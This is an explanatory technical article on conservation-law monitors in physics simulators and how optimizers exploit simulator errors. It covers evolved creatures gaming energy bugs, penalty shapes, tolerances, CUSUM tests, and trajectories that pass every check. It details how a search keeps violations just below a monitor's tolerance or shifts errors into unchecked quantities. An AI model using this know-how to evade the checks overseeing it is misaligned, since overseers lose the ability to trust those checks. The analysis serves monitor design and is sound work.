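# When conservation-law checks become part of what an optimizer is scored on

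## What is an invariant monitor, and how does it come to shape what an optimizer seeks?

An invariant monitor is a program that checks simulated motion against the laws of physics. It takes a trajectory, the sequence of states that a simulator predicts for a plan or design, and checks whether energy, momentum and similar quantities behave as those laws require. Engineers have long used such checks to find faults in simulators. A computer searching a simulator for high-scoring plans tends to find and exploit these faults, and a monitor can catch some of the plans that do so. Rejecting or penalizing those plans makes the monitor part of the score. By one argument, this undermines the check, because the search will then find plans that violate physics by amounts too small to flag or that exploit errors in quantities nobody checks.

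An optimizer is any process that searches for high-scoring plans or designs, such as evolution, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), gradient descent, or sampling many candidates and keeping the best. Its world model is the simulator it searches in, which people may write by hand or train on data. An exploit is a plan whose high score depends on an error in the world model. Exploits matter most when people intend to act on the plans, as in robotics or in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, where verifiers would prove plans safe relative to a world model.

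### Time steps and the errors they leave

Real motion is continuous, and a simulator replaces it with small jumps. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, part of the documentation for a robot simulator, sets out a typical loop. From the forces at a given moment the program computes accelerations. It updates the velocities, corrects them so that joints hold together and solid bodies stay out of each other, and then moves everything to its new position. Leaving out the correction, the rule is

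v ← v + h·a
q ← q + h·v

where h is the length of the step, a stands for the accelerations, v for the velocities and q for the positions. The name for this is semi-implicit, or symplectic, Euler integration. A simpler variant, forward Euler, moves the bodies with the velocities from before the update, and ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, a manual for another simulator, rates it the worse of the two at conserving energy.

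Either way, the program treats accelerations and velocities as constant during a step, although they actually change. The resulting gap between the simulator's output and the exact solution of its own equations is numerical error. It shrinks as h shrinks, but smaller steps take more computing time. Model-form error is the gap between the equations and the world, and changing the step size doesn't remove it. Contact between bodies is a major source of this error. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a physics engine for robotics, treats the rival mathematical models of contact as different approximations to reality, each with strengths and weaknesses.

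The length of the time step can matter a great deal. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov simulated a robot hand gripping a capsule while the arm swung about, and looked for the longest step at which the hand kept hold of it in each of four engines. That step ranged from 1/32 of a millisecond for Bullet to 16 milliseconds for MuJoCo, which the three had built. The hand kept its grip in every engine when the steps were short enough. With longer steps, they remark, an engine effectively simulates a different physics, in which the object falls. People who run optimizers still have a reason to lengthen the step, because a search may call the simulator thousands or millions of times. The MuJoCo manual notes that no simulation is ever fast enough for optimization, since any time saved allows more samples or longer plans.

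### Why a search finds the errors

In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulator. Their bodies were jointed blocks driven by small neural networks. In a typical population of 300, the best-scoring fifth survived each generation and bred. Swimmers were scored essentially on speed. Sims warned that the simulation had to be reasonably accurate, because evolution was bound to find and use any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He added that evolution could help debug a simulator, though it might not be the most practical method.

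*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts that Sims co-authored, describes what he saw. His first simulator used simple Euler integration, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors in faster motion, because it adds energy to parts that oscillate quickly. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts at high speed, and the free energy drove them through the water unrealistically fast. Jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code by knocking the corners of two of their own parts together in a certain way, which caused an error that threw them into the air.

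Creatures can come to exploit simulator errors without any intent to cheat. The score came from the simulated trajectory alone, so a metre gained through bad arithmetic counted as much as one gained through a good stroke. Creatures with a mutation that made a flipper twitch profitably left more offspring, so the twitch spread. Selection also explains how Sims's integrator could be fine on typical motion and still fail him. Over dozens of generations, a population of three hundred creatures drifts toward whatever motion scores best, which can include motion where the simulator errs in a creature's favour. The average error on typical motion therefore tells little about the error on the motion that wins.

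An optimizer can even exploit the length of a simulator's time step. Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots that Nick Cheney's group evolved in a simulator that set its time step automatically, using longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved that had only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective push sent the robots vibrating quickly across the floor.

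Some disappointing winners are not exploits in this sense. When Sims first rewarded speed over land, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, converting height into speed as they would under real physics. The fault was in the score, so an energy check would correctly have passed them.

### Invariants, residuals and tolerances

An invariant is a quantity or balance that physics requires to hold along a trajectory. The schoolbook example is constant total energy, but a working robot doesn't have it, because its motors put energy in and friction takes energy out. When Erez and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid whose energy stayed constant, they had to remove the ground and gravity and then switch off the joint limits, the contacts and the motors. For a machine that does anything useful the invariant has to be a balance:

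change in energy = work done by the motors − losses

Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, derive the full version for a robot arm. Its energy is kinetic plus gravitational,

E = ½ q̇ᵀM(q)q̇ + U(q)

where q̇ lists the joint speeds, M(q) is the arm's inertia in the pose q, and U(q) is the energy it has by virtue of its height. The equations of motion then give

dE/dt = q̇ᵀτ_motor + q̇ᵀτ_outside − q̇ᵀτ_friction

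Each term on the right is a torque multiplied by a speed, which is a power. These are the power the motors supply, the power supplied by anything pushing on the arm from outside, and the power lost to friction.

The residual is the measured amount by which a trajectory breaks an invariant. Suppose that over one second the motors of a simulated arm do 50 joules of work, friction dissipates 8, and nothing else adds or removes energy. The arm's energy should rise by 42 joules. If the energy computed from the simulator's states rises by 42.3 joules instead, the residual is the 0.3 joules that the motors and friction don't account for.

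Haddadin and colleagues built their monitor to detect when a real robot arm has hit something. It tracks a residual r that follows dr/dt = k(P − r), where P is the power from outside and k sets how quickly r responds. The residual settles toward the power the motors don't account for and decays to zero once contact ends. Unexplained power suggests a collision on a real arm, but in a simulation, where the program knows every outside force, it points to an error in the simulator.

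A monitor needs a tolerance, a residual below which it raises no alarm, even though in theory any nonzero residual is a violation. Haddadin and colleagues list what disturbs the signal on a robot arm that nobody is touching: noise in the current, position and velocity measurements, errors in the model of the robot, and friction that varies with load and temperature. They set the tolerance by running the robot without contact for long enough, recording the largest residual, and adding a safety margin. Gravina, Nunziante and De Luca (2024) define an energy residual that is exactly zero in free motion, but they too declare a collision only when it reaches a positive threshold. Haddadin and colleagues acknowledge that with such a tolerance, light contacts can go unnoticed.

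A simulator has no sensor noise unless somebody adds it, but its energy still doesn't balance exactly, because its steps have finite length and its numbers have finitely many digits. Some engines also break the balance by design. In the notes to a benchmark of robot simulators, Legged Robotics explains that a common correction for bodies that have drifted out of position adds an artificial force, so the system no longer preserves energy or momentum. *Statement of energy balance*, a page of the manual for the engineering program Abaqus, counts ten kinds of energy, work and heat, and the total is still only approximately constant, generally to within 1%. For a total of 1,000 joules, that is ten joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight by about a metre. A monitor with a tolerance of zero would flag practically every trajectory, so it couldn't help the user tell sound physics from exploits.

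A tolerance set by calibration is based on runs in which nothing is trying to produce a large residual. The largest residual in those runs is a sensible limit for ordinary motion, but it doesn't show how much an optimizer could gain while staying below it.

### Four uses of a monitor

A monitor's effect on a search depends on where its output goes. The mildest use is diagnosis after the run. Erez and colleagues plotted the drift in energy and momentum against speed for five physics engines, and Legged Robotics ran energy and momentum tests on a simulated four-legged robot. In work like this, the results go to people choosing a simulator, not to an optimizer. A check whose results never reach the optimizer is a held-out check, and it stays informative because nothing has selected the trajectories for passing it.

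A filter discards flagged plans and leaves the scores of the rest unchanged. Sims used one to examine each creature's body before it swam or walked. Creatures with too many parts, or with parts that persistently overlapped, got a fitness of zero and left no offspring. These checks covered the starting state, not conservation along a trajectory. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, came closer to a monitor in the present sense when they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on a commercial physics engine, generally with steps of 0.05 seconds. Some of their creatures moved so violently that numerical errors accumulated until the body flew apart. The engine issued warnings as that point approached, so Taylor and Massey counted the warnings for each creature and aborted any that exceeded a set number. This limit acted as a tolerance, since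 a creature just under it kept its full score. They also describe the work of Thomas Ray, who picked parents by their looks and deliberately kept creatures whose parts flew apart and came back together, rejecting only those that never recovered. Because Ray selected by eye, his creatures are no evidence that a filter pushes a search toward its limit, but they do show that bodies can repeatedly break an engine's constraints and still recover.

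A penalty lowers the score by an amount that depends on the monitor's residual or flag. A designer might score a swimmer by its distance minus some multiple of the residual in excess of the tolerance. The optimizer then has a graded signal to follow, because a plan that violates the balance slightly less scores slightly better. A violation still raises the score if the distance it adds exceeds the penalty, and a violation below the tolerance is not penalized.

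In a repair loop, the check's output goes to people or to another program, who patch the simulator or the score and then restart the search. No single run has to contain the check, but the series of runs does, because each new search starts with the last exploit removed. Sims went through such a loop, and the system he published had a more accurate integrator that estimated its own error and adapted the time step. Lehman and colleagues report that after the patches, his creatures found ways of moving that did not violate physics. Cheney's group increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size for the robots and adjusted the rule for the time step. Patching went less well for William Punch, who was working with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed every atom at the same point in space, so the physicists patched their energy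 model to forbid this. The next search again returned excellent energies, this time by violating another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### The two predictions

The claim that a monitor becomes unreliable once it affects the score combines two predictions, and evidence for one may not support the other.

One prediction is that violations in the quantity the monitor measures will shrink to just below the tolerance. The residuals of winning plans should then cluster just under the tolerance, and halving the tolerance should move the cluster down with it. The prediction fails if exploits disappear once a monitor flags them, which could happen because a small violation improves the score too little to affect the ranking, or because a plan without an exploit scores just as well.

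The other prediction is that errors move to quantities nobody checks. The energy residual might fall to zero while the plan still benefits from a different fault. Haddadin and colleagues give one reason this is possible. Their energy signal cannot detect a contact force perpendicular to the motion of the contact point, because such a force transfers no power, but the force can still change where the arm goes. To test the prediction, an experimenter needs a held-out check, a measure of error that is not part of the score, and must see whether it gets worse as the monitored residual improves.

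Punch's carbon atoms fit the second prediction, but Sims's patched creatures count against it. Both cases are anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" of surprising results, so the collection cannot show how often either outcome occurs.

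## Why do violations settle just below the level that triggers a penalty?

Suppose a monitor flags any energy residual above half a joule, and a flag lowers the score. If each increase in unexplained energy raises the score slightly, the best plan has a residual of almost exactly half a joule, because a plan with a smaller residual would score lower than a similar plan with a larger one still under the limit. This argument assumes little about the search except that it finds good plans. It also assumes that violations raise the score and that small ones are not penalized, and the mathematics of constrained optimization shows how much the result depends on each of these two assumptions.

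### When a limit binds

Write S(x) for the score of a plan x, r(x) for the size of its residual and ε for the tolerance. If flagged plans cannot win, the optimizer's problem is to

maximize S(x) subject to r(x) ≤ ε

At the best plan the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions hold, provided that S and r are smooth and the limit is mathematically well behaved there. They require a number μ, the multiplier, for which

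∇S = μ∇r
μ ≥ 0
μ(r − ε) = 0

Here ∇S and ∇r are gradients, the directions in which the score and the residual rise fastest. When μ is positive, they point the same way, so no small change to the plan can raise the score without also raising the residual. The last line is called complementary slackness. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either the residual equals the tolerance or the multiplier is zero. A limit with a positive multiplier is binding, meaning that it keeps the score from rising further.

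The multiplier is also the score gained per unit of extra tolerance. Suppose the best score available with a residual of r joules is 100 + 2r − r². This extra energy helps the creature up to one joule and throws it off balance beyond that. With a tolerance of 0.5 joules, the best plan has a residual of 0.5 joules, and the multiplier is the slope there, 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 point per joule. With a tolerance of 3 joules, the best plan has a residual of only one joule. The slope there is zero, so loosening the tolerance gains nothing, and violations don't cluster at the limit.

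An experimenter can estimate the multiplier by running the same search at two tolerances and dividing the difference in best scores by the difference in tolerance. An estimate near zero suggests that the tolerance isn't affecting the result. A positive estimate doesn't prove an exploit, because a tight tolerance can also exclude good plans whose scores don't depend on numerical error. Fast motion, for example, usually has more of this error than slow motion.

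Constrained reinforcement learning, which trains policies (rules for choosing actions) to earn reward while keeping some cost below a limit, offers some evidence of how real optimizers behave near a limit. Many of its training programs raise the multiplier while the cost exceeds the limit and lower it afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". Two papers report results that a binding limit would produce. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on what they see, agents trained this way stayed close to whatever safety limit the experimenters set, and earned less reward when the limit was tighter. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a language model, whose answers became more helpful and less harmless as the limit on harm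 loosened.

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) capped the average thruster power of simulated underwater vehicles. The penalty multiplier rose while a policy exceeded its power budget, then fell and levelled off. In one task, a vehicle with tilting propellers had to hover at a fixed point. The cap cut its power by 60.7%, but its success rate fell from 71% to 56%, so some of the lost power had been useful. In all these experiments, the limits apply to real features of the task, such as power or harm, and not to simulator errors. The experiments show how optimizers treat a limit on something useful, but not how often a simulator's errors are useful.

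Actual searches don't land exactly on the limit. The textbook warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly permits violations, while one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious. *HASARD* reports fluctuations that kept agents from meeting the limit consistently. In an evolutionary search whose offspring vary at random, a parent right at the limit will also have many offspring over it, so lineages that stay slightly below the limit can do better. Violations should therefore cluster a little below the tolerance, at a distance that depends on how noisy the search is.

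### The shape of the penalty

A penalty lowers the score of a plan that violates a conservation law but doesn't rule the plan out. The size of the violation in the best-scoring plan depends on how the deduction grows with the residual. To compare penalties of different shapes, suppose that each joule of residual adds a points to the score before the penalty, and let λ be the weight of the penalty. The examples use a = 2, λ = 5, a tolerance of 0.5 joules and a flat deduction F of 30 points.

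| Deduction from the score | Residual of the best plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic: λr² | a/(2λ) | 0.2 J |
| Linear: λr | 0 if λ > a | 0 J |
| Linear with a free zone: λ(r − ε) above ε, nothing below | ε if λ > a | 0.5 J |
| Flat fine: F above ε, nothing below | ε, or the largest violation available | 0.5 J, unless violations above 15.5 J are possible |

Under the quadratic penalty, a violation of size r changes the score by ar − λr². The slope, a − 2λr, is positive at r = 0, so a small enough violation always raises the score. The score peaks where the slope reaches zero, at r = a/(2λ). Increasing λ tenfold makes this residual ten times smaller, but no finite λ makes it zero.

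Under the linear penalty, a residual of r changes the score by (a − λ)r. Once λ exceeds a, every violation lowers the score, however small, so the best plan has no residual. Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, describe the same contrast in statistics. Squared penalties recover the solution of the constrained problem only as their weight tends to infinity, while absolute-value penalties, which are linear on either side of zero, recover it at a finite weight.

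If only the part of a violation above a tolerance ε is penalized, violations cluster at ε again. Each joule of violation up to ε adds a points to the plan's score. Beyond ε, each joule still adds a points but also incurs a penalty of λ points. When λ is greater than a, the score therefore falls by λ − a points per joule beyond ε, so it peaks exactly at ε. Increasing λ further makes the score fall faster beyond the peak but doesn't move the peak.

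A fixed penalty F also leaves the best plan at ε if larger violations gain too little to offset it. But the penalty doesn't grow with the violation, so a plan that has already incurred it can violate the balance further without losing any more score. Exceeding the tolerance improves the score if the simulator allows a violation r for which the extra gain, a(r − ε), is greater than F. In the example, this is true of any bug that can supply more than 15.5 joules, and the best plan then takes all the energy the bug can supply.

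### The case for a linear penalty

The linear penalty is a real objection to the claim that a check stops working once it affects the score, because it makes the check part of the score and yet, in theory, removes the violation completely. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. Zhou and Lange state that, in general, the penalty's weight must exceed every multiplier of the constrained problem. When the limit on the residual is zero, the multiplier is a, the rate at which the score rises as the violation first increases from zero. If the problem is convex, meaning it has no misleading local optima, a large enough weight gives the penalized and constrained problems the same solutions, given a further mild condition.

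The designer doesn't need to match a exactly, since any larger weight works. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found this pattern in practice with a penalty-based method. The cost sometimes failed to settle when the weight was too small, but the learning curves were almost identical across weights that were large enough.

A quadratic penalty can reach zero too, with some help. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a linear charge m per unit of residual and adjusts it between runs. The best plan then has

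r = (a − m)/(2λ)

In the example above, the residual is 0.2 joules when m = 0. The method then raises m by 2λr, which is 2 points per joule, and the residual in the next run is zero. If the gain varies from plan to plan, the method needs more rounds, but nobody has to know a in advance. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the method's use in inverse design, where a program searches for a shape or a control signal while a neural network solves the equations of physics. The physics residual and the design goal often conflict when a program adds them together, so some researchers solve a sequence of penalized problems instead.

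The linear penalty works as promised only if someone knows a bound on a. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls the smallest sufficient weight the "least exact penalty parameter" and gives techniques for bounding it from above, but *Parallel Optimization* (2026) notes that the threshold is not known in practice. For a physics simulator, the bound would have to cover exploits that nobody has found. If a collision bug gains 10 points with only 0.1 joules of unexplained energy, it gains 100 points per joule, and a weight of 5 would subtract only 0.5 points. An adaptive multiplier can catch up after the search finds such a bug, but it may be slow. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents inside a learned world model with a multiplier set from measured costs. On one continuous-control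 task, the multiplier rose too slowly to meet a tight limit. Updating it in steps ten times as large met the limit but lowered the reward.

A linear penalty has a kink at zero, which many gradient methods handle badly, so programmers often round it off. *Parallel Optimization* treats a penalty that is quadratic for small violations and linear for larger ones, and concludes that the solution satisfies the constraints only approximately. If the rounded part has width w and the penalty there is λr²/(2w), the best plan keeps a residual of aw/λ. In the running example, a width of 0.1 joules leaves a residual of 0.04 joules. This is small, and a designer can shrink it further by narrowing the rounded part.

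The other requirement, a residual free of noise, is harder to meet. The linear penalty avoids penalizing sound plans only if their residual is zero, and a simulator with finite steps rarely achieves that. *SafeDreamer* (2023), a method for training agents safely in a learned world model, had the same problem with costs. It set the cost limit above zero because its learned cost model could return a small positive value even in a completely safe state. For simpler inputs, where it could calculate the cost without that model, it set the limit to zero.

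Without a free zone, a heavy linear penalty also penalizes ordinary numerical error. At 100 points per joule, a sound plan with a residual of 0.3 joules loses 30 points, so the optimizer will favour slow motion with little contact, where the simulator errs least. Shmueli and Shperberg saw a comparable effect in simulated StarCraft battles, where agents were penalized for losing units, which is as much a part of fighting as numerical error is of simulation. When the penalty multiplier was five times the value that gives losses and reward equal weight, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. A designer can spare sound plans by adding a free zone, but then the best plan will again have a residual of ε, the edge of that zone.

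The residual must also measure the quantity that matters. Besides the power cap, Wang and colleagues tested a fixed reward for small thruster commands as a proxy for low power. In six of the twelve combinations of vehicle and task, policies trained with this reward drew more power than policies trained with no energy term. The team attributes this partly to the proxy and partly to using one fixed weight everywhere.

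The objection therefore holds where a program can compute the invariant exactly and sound plans satisfy it exactly. A check that the number of particles never changes could plausibly meet both conditions. An energy check in a simulation with motors, friction and contact is unlikely to, so it needs a tolerance.

### Small violations that add up

Many checks apply their tolerance to each time step, and a long trajectory has thousands of steps. Even if the tolerance is small compared with the energy of the motion, the errors it allows can add up to a large violation.

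The standard illustration is a mass on a spring, which should swing forever with constant energy. Let ω be its frequency in radians per second, q its position and v its velocity. Explicit Euler integration, another name for the forward Euler rule, updates both from their old values:

q′ = q + hv
v′ = v − hω²q

Per unit of mass, the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²q²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

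E′ = ½[(v − hω²q)² + ω²(q + hv)²]

The terms containing the product qv cancel, and what remains is

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E

So every step multiplies the energy by the same factor, always greater than one. Vivek, Martin de Diego and Banavar (2026), in *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems*, plot an example with hω = 0.1 over 50 steps, and the simulated path spirals outward. By the formula, the energy grows by 64% over those steps. *High precision applications of lattice gauge theories* (2017) derives the same steady increase and describes the error as unbounded. With symplectic Euler, the energy oscillates within fixed bounds, so a better integrator removes this particular fault.

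Now suppose that a monitor flags any step in which the energy changes by more than 0.1%. A plan passes if h²ω² is at most 0.001, which means that hω can be as large as about 0.0316. At that value the energy after 1,000 steps is

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.72

times what it was at the start, and no step has raised an alarm. The swing is 65% wider, after only about five cycles. Over 10,000 steps the factor is about 22,000.

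If the score rises with energy, an optimizer that controls how fast a part oscillates can find the best setting, which is the highest frequency the monitor allows. With steps of one millisecond, a part oscillating at 10 hertz would multiply its energy by 51 in a second, but the monitor would flag it because each step would add 0.39%. At 5 hertz the energy grows by a factor of 2.68 and the plan passes. The limit is just over 5 hertz. Halving the tolerance lowers it to about 3.6 hertz and the growth factor to 1.65, so a tighter tolerance shrinks the exploit but doesn't eliminate it. Sims's swimmers, whose fast twitching Lehman and colleagues describe, exploited this kind of error with no monitor to limit the frequency.

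### Testing the running total

The natural response is to test the total change in energy as well as the change at each step. A 1% limit on the total would flag the oscillator at its tenth step.

How tight such a limit can be depends on how ordinary errors accumulate. Suppose that the errors in a sound simulation are independent from step to step, average zero and have a typical size, or standard deviation, of σ. Over N steps they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of σ√N, as in a random walk. A limit of 4σ on each step is about as tight as a designer can make it for 10,000 steps, because the largest of 10,000 normally distributed errors is usually near 4σ. If every step errs by just under 4σ in the same direction, the total is

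4σ × 10,000 = 40,000σ

A limit of 4σ√N on the sum permits only

4σ × √10,000 = 400σ

If σ is one millijoule, an optimizer limited only by the single-step test can gain 40 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram robot about four metres. Adding the limit on the sum reduces this a hundredfold to 0.4 joules, enough for four centimetres. The monitor has to test the sum at every step and not just at the end, or a plan could use 30 joules of spurious energy to jump, lose them on landing, and still pass.

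The calculation assumes that errors cancel, and some don't. *WHFast* (2015), a paper on an integrator for planetary orbits, separates three sources of energy error. The approximation in a symplectic integrator leaves an error that stays within fixed bounds. Unbiased rounding produces an error that grows in proportion to √N, which astronomers call Brouwer's law. Any bias in the program adds an error that grows in proportion to N. Careful programmers can keep bias out for a very long time. *Revisiting high-order Taylor methods for astrodynamics and celestial mechanics* (2021) reports an integrator that followed Brouwer's law for at least a billion of the system's characteristic periods, and treats linear error growth as a sign of bias. *Reducing and monitoring round-off error propagation for symplectic implicit Runge-Kutta schemes* (2017) uses a similar test, which compares the distribution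 of energy jumps between samples with the bell curve that independent errors should produce.

These examples come from smooth orbital motion and careful arithmetic. *A wider state, not wider arithmetic, for single-precision time integration* (2026) explains how rounding errors can keep the same sign. If a program stores positions to the nearest micrometre and has to advance a body by 10.3 micrometres per step, it advances the body by 10 and loses 0.3 each time. After 10,000 steps, the body is three millimetres behind. Shorter steps make this worse because more of them fit into the same period. Robot simulators also have contact and position corrections, whose energy errors may be biased in one direction throughout a motion.

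Bias in sound runs forces the designer to loosen the limit on the sum. A bias of 0.1σ per step adds 1,000σ over 10,000 steps, so the limit would have to rise from 400σ to about 1,400σ to avoid penalizing sound plans. Subtracting the average bias helps if the bias is the same for all motions. If it varies, the optimizer can search for motions with more bias than the calibration runs had.

A limit on the whole sum is also slow to react, because it has to allow for the error of the entire run. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in industry, reacts faster to a persistent drift. It keeps a running sum C and subtracts a small allowance c at every step:

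C_new = max(0, C_old + r − c)

Here r is the signed residual of the current step, positive for unexplained gains. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a level H. Ordinary errors average zero, so the allowance c keeps bringing the sum back down, but a drift larger than c accumulates until it triggers the alarm. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect unexplained losses.

Raising H reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the allowance is 0.25σ and the drift is 0.5σ per step, too small to notice in any single step. With H at 10σ, the alarm comes after about 40 steps. But a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors gives a false alarm about once every 2,000 steps in a sound simulation, or several times in a run of 10,000. With H at 20σ, detection takes about 80 steps and false alarms come about once in 300,000 steps, so roughly 97% of sound 10,000-step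 runs have none.

Even then, a plan can gain c per step indefinitely without raising the CUSUM above zero. Over N steps, it can gain at most cN + H without an alarm, which is 2,520σ for 10,000 steps and the higher alarm level. The limit on the whole sum is stricter over that span, allowing only 400σ. CUSUM is much stricter on short bursts. It permits only 45σ in any 100 steps, while the limit on the whole sum would let a plan gain all 400σ in that time, at 4σ per step. A monitor can run both tests together.

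A steady drift of just under 0.04σ per step passes all of these tests unless ordinary noise pushes the total over its limit. This drift is a twenty-fifth of the usual error in a step, but over 10,000 steps it adds up to nearly the full 400σ. How much that energy matters depends on the task. If σ is one millijoule, the total is about 0.4 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram robot by four centimetres or a five-gram robot by eight metres.

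## How can a trajectory pass every conservation check and still be wrong?

A tighter tolerance helps only with errors that the monitor measures. Many different motions from a given starting state satisfy the conservation laws, but the laws of mechanics usually predict only one of them. A trajectory can therefore have zero residual in every monitored quantity and still be wrong.

### Counting what the checks leave open

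A robot floating in empty space might have 20 degrees of freedom, six for the position and orientation of its body and 14 for its joints. Each degree of freedom also has a speed, so 40 numbers describe the robot's state. With its motors off and no friction, its energy, the three components of its linear momentum and the three components of its angular momentum all stay constant, which puts seven conditions on those 40 numbers.

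*Preserving multiple first integrals by discrete gradients* (Dahlby, Owren and Yaguchi, 2010) gives the general rule that a state with m variables and q independent conserved quantities must stay on a surface of dimension m − q. For the robot this dimension is 40 − 7 = 33, so a simulator can err in 33 independent directions without changing any of the seven quantities. *AI Poincaré* (2020), an algorithm that searches for unknown conservation laws, uses the same rule to count them. It estimates the dimension of the set of states that a trajectory visits and subtracts this from the number of variables.

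An error in a random direction would almost certainly change the energy or a momentum at least slightly, so the count doesn't mean that 33 out of 40 faults would escape a monitor. An invisible error has to leave all seven quantities unchanged, which is unlikely to happen by chance. It is much more likely in a simulator built to preserve those quantities, or in a search that keeps only the plans that pass.

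Ground contact and motors weaken even these seven conditions. For a walking robot, the monitor has to check balances instead, and it normally takes the forces from the simulator. Suppose the simulated ground pushes a foot upward with 500 newtons for a tenth of a second, where real ground would push with 300. The push adds 50 newton-seconds of momentum instead of 30. But the monitor also uses the simulated force to calculate the expected change, so it finds no residual. Likewise, if a simulated motor delivers more torque than the real one can, the monitor includes the extra work in its energy balance and finds no residual.

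A monitor that instead infers the ground force from the robot's motion generally has no momentum conditions left to use as checks. The ground can exert three components of force and three of torque, and solving for these six unknowns takes all six conditions.

### Two carts that never touch

A 1 kg cart rolls at 3 m/s along a frictionless track toward another 1 kg cart at rest. In an elastic collision, carts of equal mass swap velocities, so the first should stop and the second should leave at 3 m/s. But a simulator could make the swap while the carts are still a metre apart.

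| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3 kg m/s | 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 kg m/s |
| Energy | ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 J | ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 J |

Both totals are exactly right, but the second cart has started moving without being touched. The first cart stops a metre short. It would have needed a third of a second to cover that metre, so the second cart starts a third of a second too early and stays one metre ahead of its true path. Because the masses are equal, the two position errors cancel, and even the centre of mass is in the right place.

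If the score depends on how soon the second cart crosses a finish line, the fault improves its time by a third of a second. The residual is zero throughout, so neither a linear penalty of any weight nor a limit on the running total would change this. A separate energy balance for each cart would reveal the fault, because the first cart loses 4.5 joules without touching anything. A check of the full equations of motion would also reveal it.

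### The right path at the wrong time

In some systems, the conserved quantities determine the path. A planet moving in a plane around a fixed sun has four state variables and three independent invariants, so it can move only along a one-dimensional curve, its orbit. Dahlby and colleagues simulated such a planet for 50,000 steps, at about 31 steps per orbit. With a standard method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, the planet spiralled inward and the solution eventually blew up. When they corrected the method to preserve energy, the elliptical orbit gradually rotated. When they instead preserved a quantity related to the ellipse's orientation, the rotation stopped, but the orbit shrank toward a smaller circle. Preserving both worked better, and with every invariant preserved the planet stayed exactly on its ellipse.

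The computed states still contained errors, which shrank with the step size no faster than the underlying method allowed. The planet couldn't leave the ellipse, so these errors put it ahead of or behind its true position.

A mass on a spring shows how this happens. The midpoint rule updates position and velocity using averages of their old and new values:

q′ = q + h(v + v′)/2
v′ = v − hω²(q + q′)/2

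The energy per unit of mass changes by

½(v′ − v)(v′ + v) + ½ω²(q′ − q)(q′ + q)

Substituting the two rules turns the first term into −¼hω²(q + q′)(v + v′) and the second into the same expression with a plus sign. They cancel, so the energy never changes. But each step advances the oscillation by an angle of 2·arctan(hω/2) instead of hω. With hω = 0.5, or about 13 steps per cycle, the angle is 0.490 radians instead of 0.5, so the simulated mass runs 2% slow and is half a cycle behind after 25 cycles. A robot that relied on such a simulation to time its passage through a swinging gate could walk into the gate.

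*An explicit integrator uniform in the true anomaly* (Cieśliński and Jurgielewicz, 2025) solves this problem for orbits. Its method moves the planet through equal angles, keeps it exactly on its orbit, and then calculates the time of each position from Kepler's equation, which relates a planet's angle to the time. Apart from rounding, both the path and the timing are exact. The method relies on the exact solution for two bodies, and a robot with joints and contacts generally has no such solution.

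### Errors that cancel

Recall the simulated arm whose motors do 50 joules of work while friction dissipates 8. Suppose a collision bug adds 5 joules to the hand, and the simulator overstates the friction in one joint, so that friction removes 13 joules in all. The arm's energy rises by

50 + 5 − 13 = 42 joules

which is the correct total. A monitor that calculates friction from a separate, accurate model finds no residual, although the hand has energy it shouldn't have. A monitor that takes the friction from the simulator would expect a rise of only 37 joules and flag the other five. But it would also accept any friction the simulator applied, however unrealistic, as long as the sums agreed.

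In *A total energy error analysis of dynamical cores and physics-dynamics coupling*, Lauritzen and Williamson (2019) found real examples in a climate model, the Community Atmosphere Model. Climate modellers want total energy to balance within about 0.01 watts per square metre (W/m²). The paper reports false energy sources and sinks of roughly +0.6 W/m² from a mismatch between two energy formulas, −0.6 from the code that moves the air, +0.5 from the way heating and other changes are passed to that code from the rest of the model, and +0.3 from pressure changes as air gains or loses moisture. The model then closes the budget by adding the same temperature correction everywhere. Lauritzen and Williamson warn that a correct total isn't enough because errors offset each other, and that local errors can be at least ten times larger than global ones.

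They also found that the losses were smaller in simpler tests. The code that moves the air lost 0.6 watts per square metre in the default setup, but only about 0.02 in a test without moisture and 0.14 on a planet without mountains. A tolerance based on the simpler tests would have been far too low for the default setup.

A learned world model can have a similar correction built in. *CAMulator* (2025), a fast learned substitute for the same atmosphere model, rescales air temperature until the global energy residual is zero. This keeps total energy from drifting, but it also means a check on total energy can no longer find a fault.

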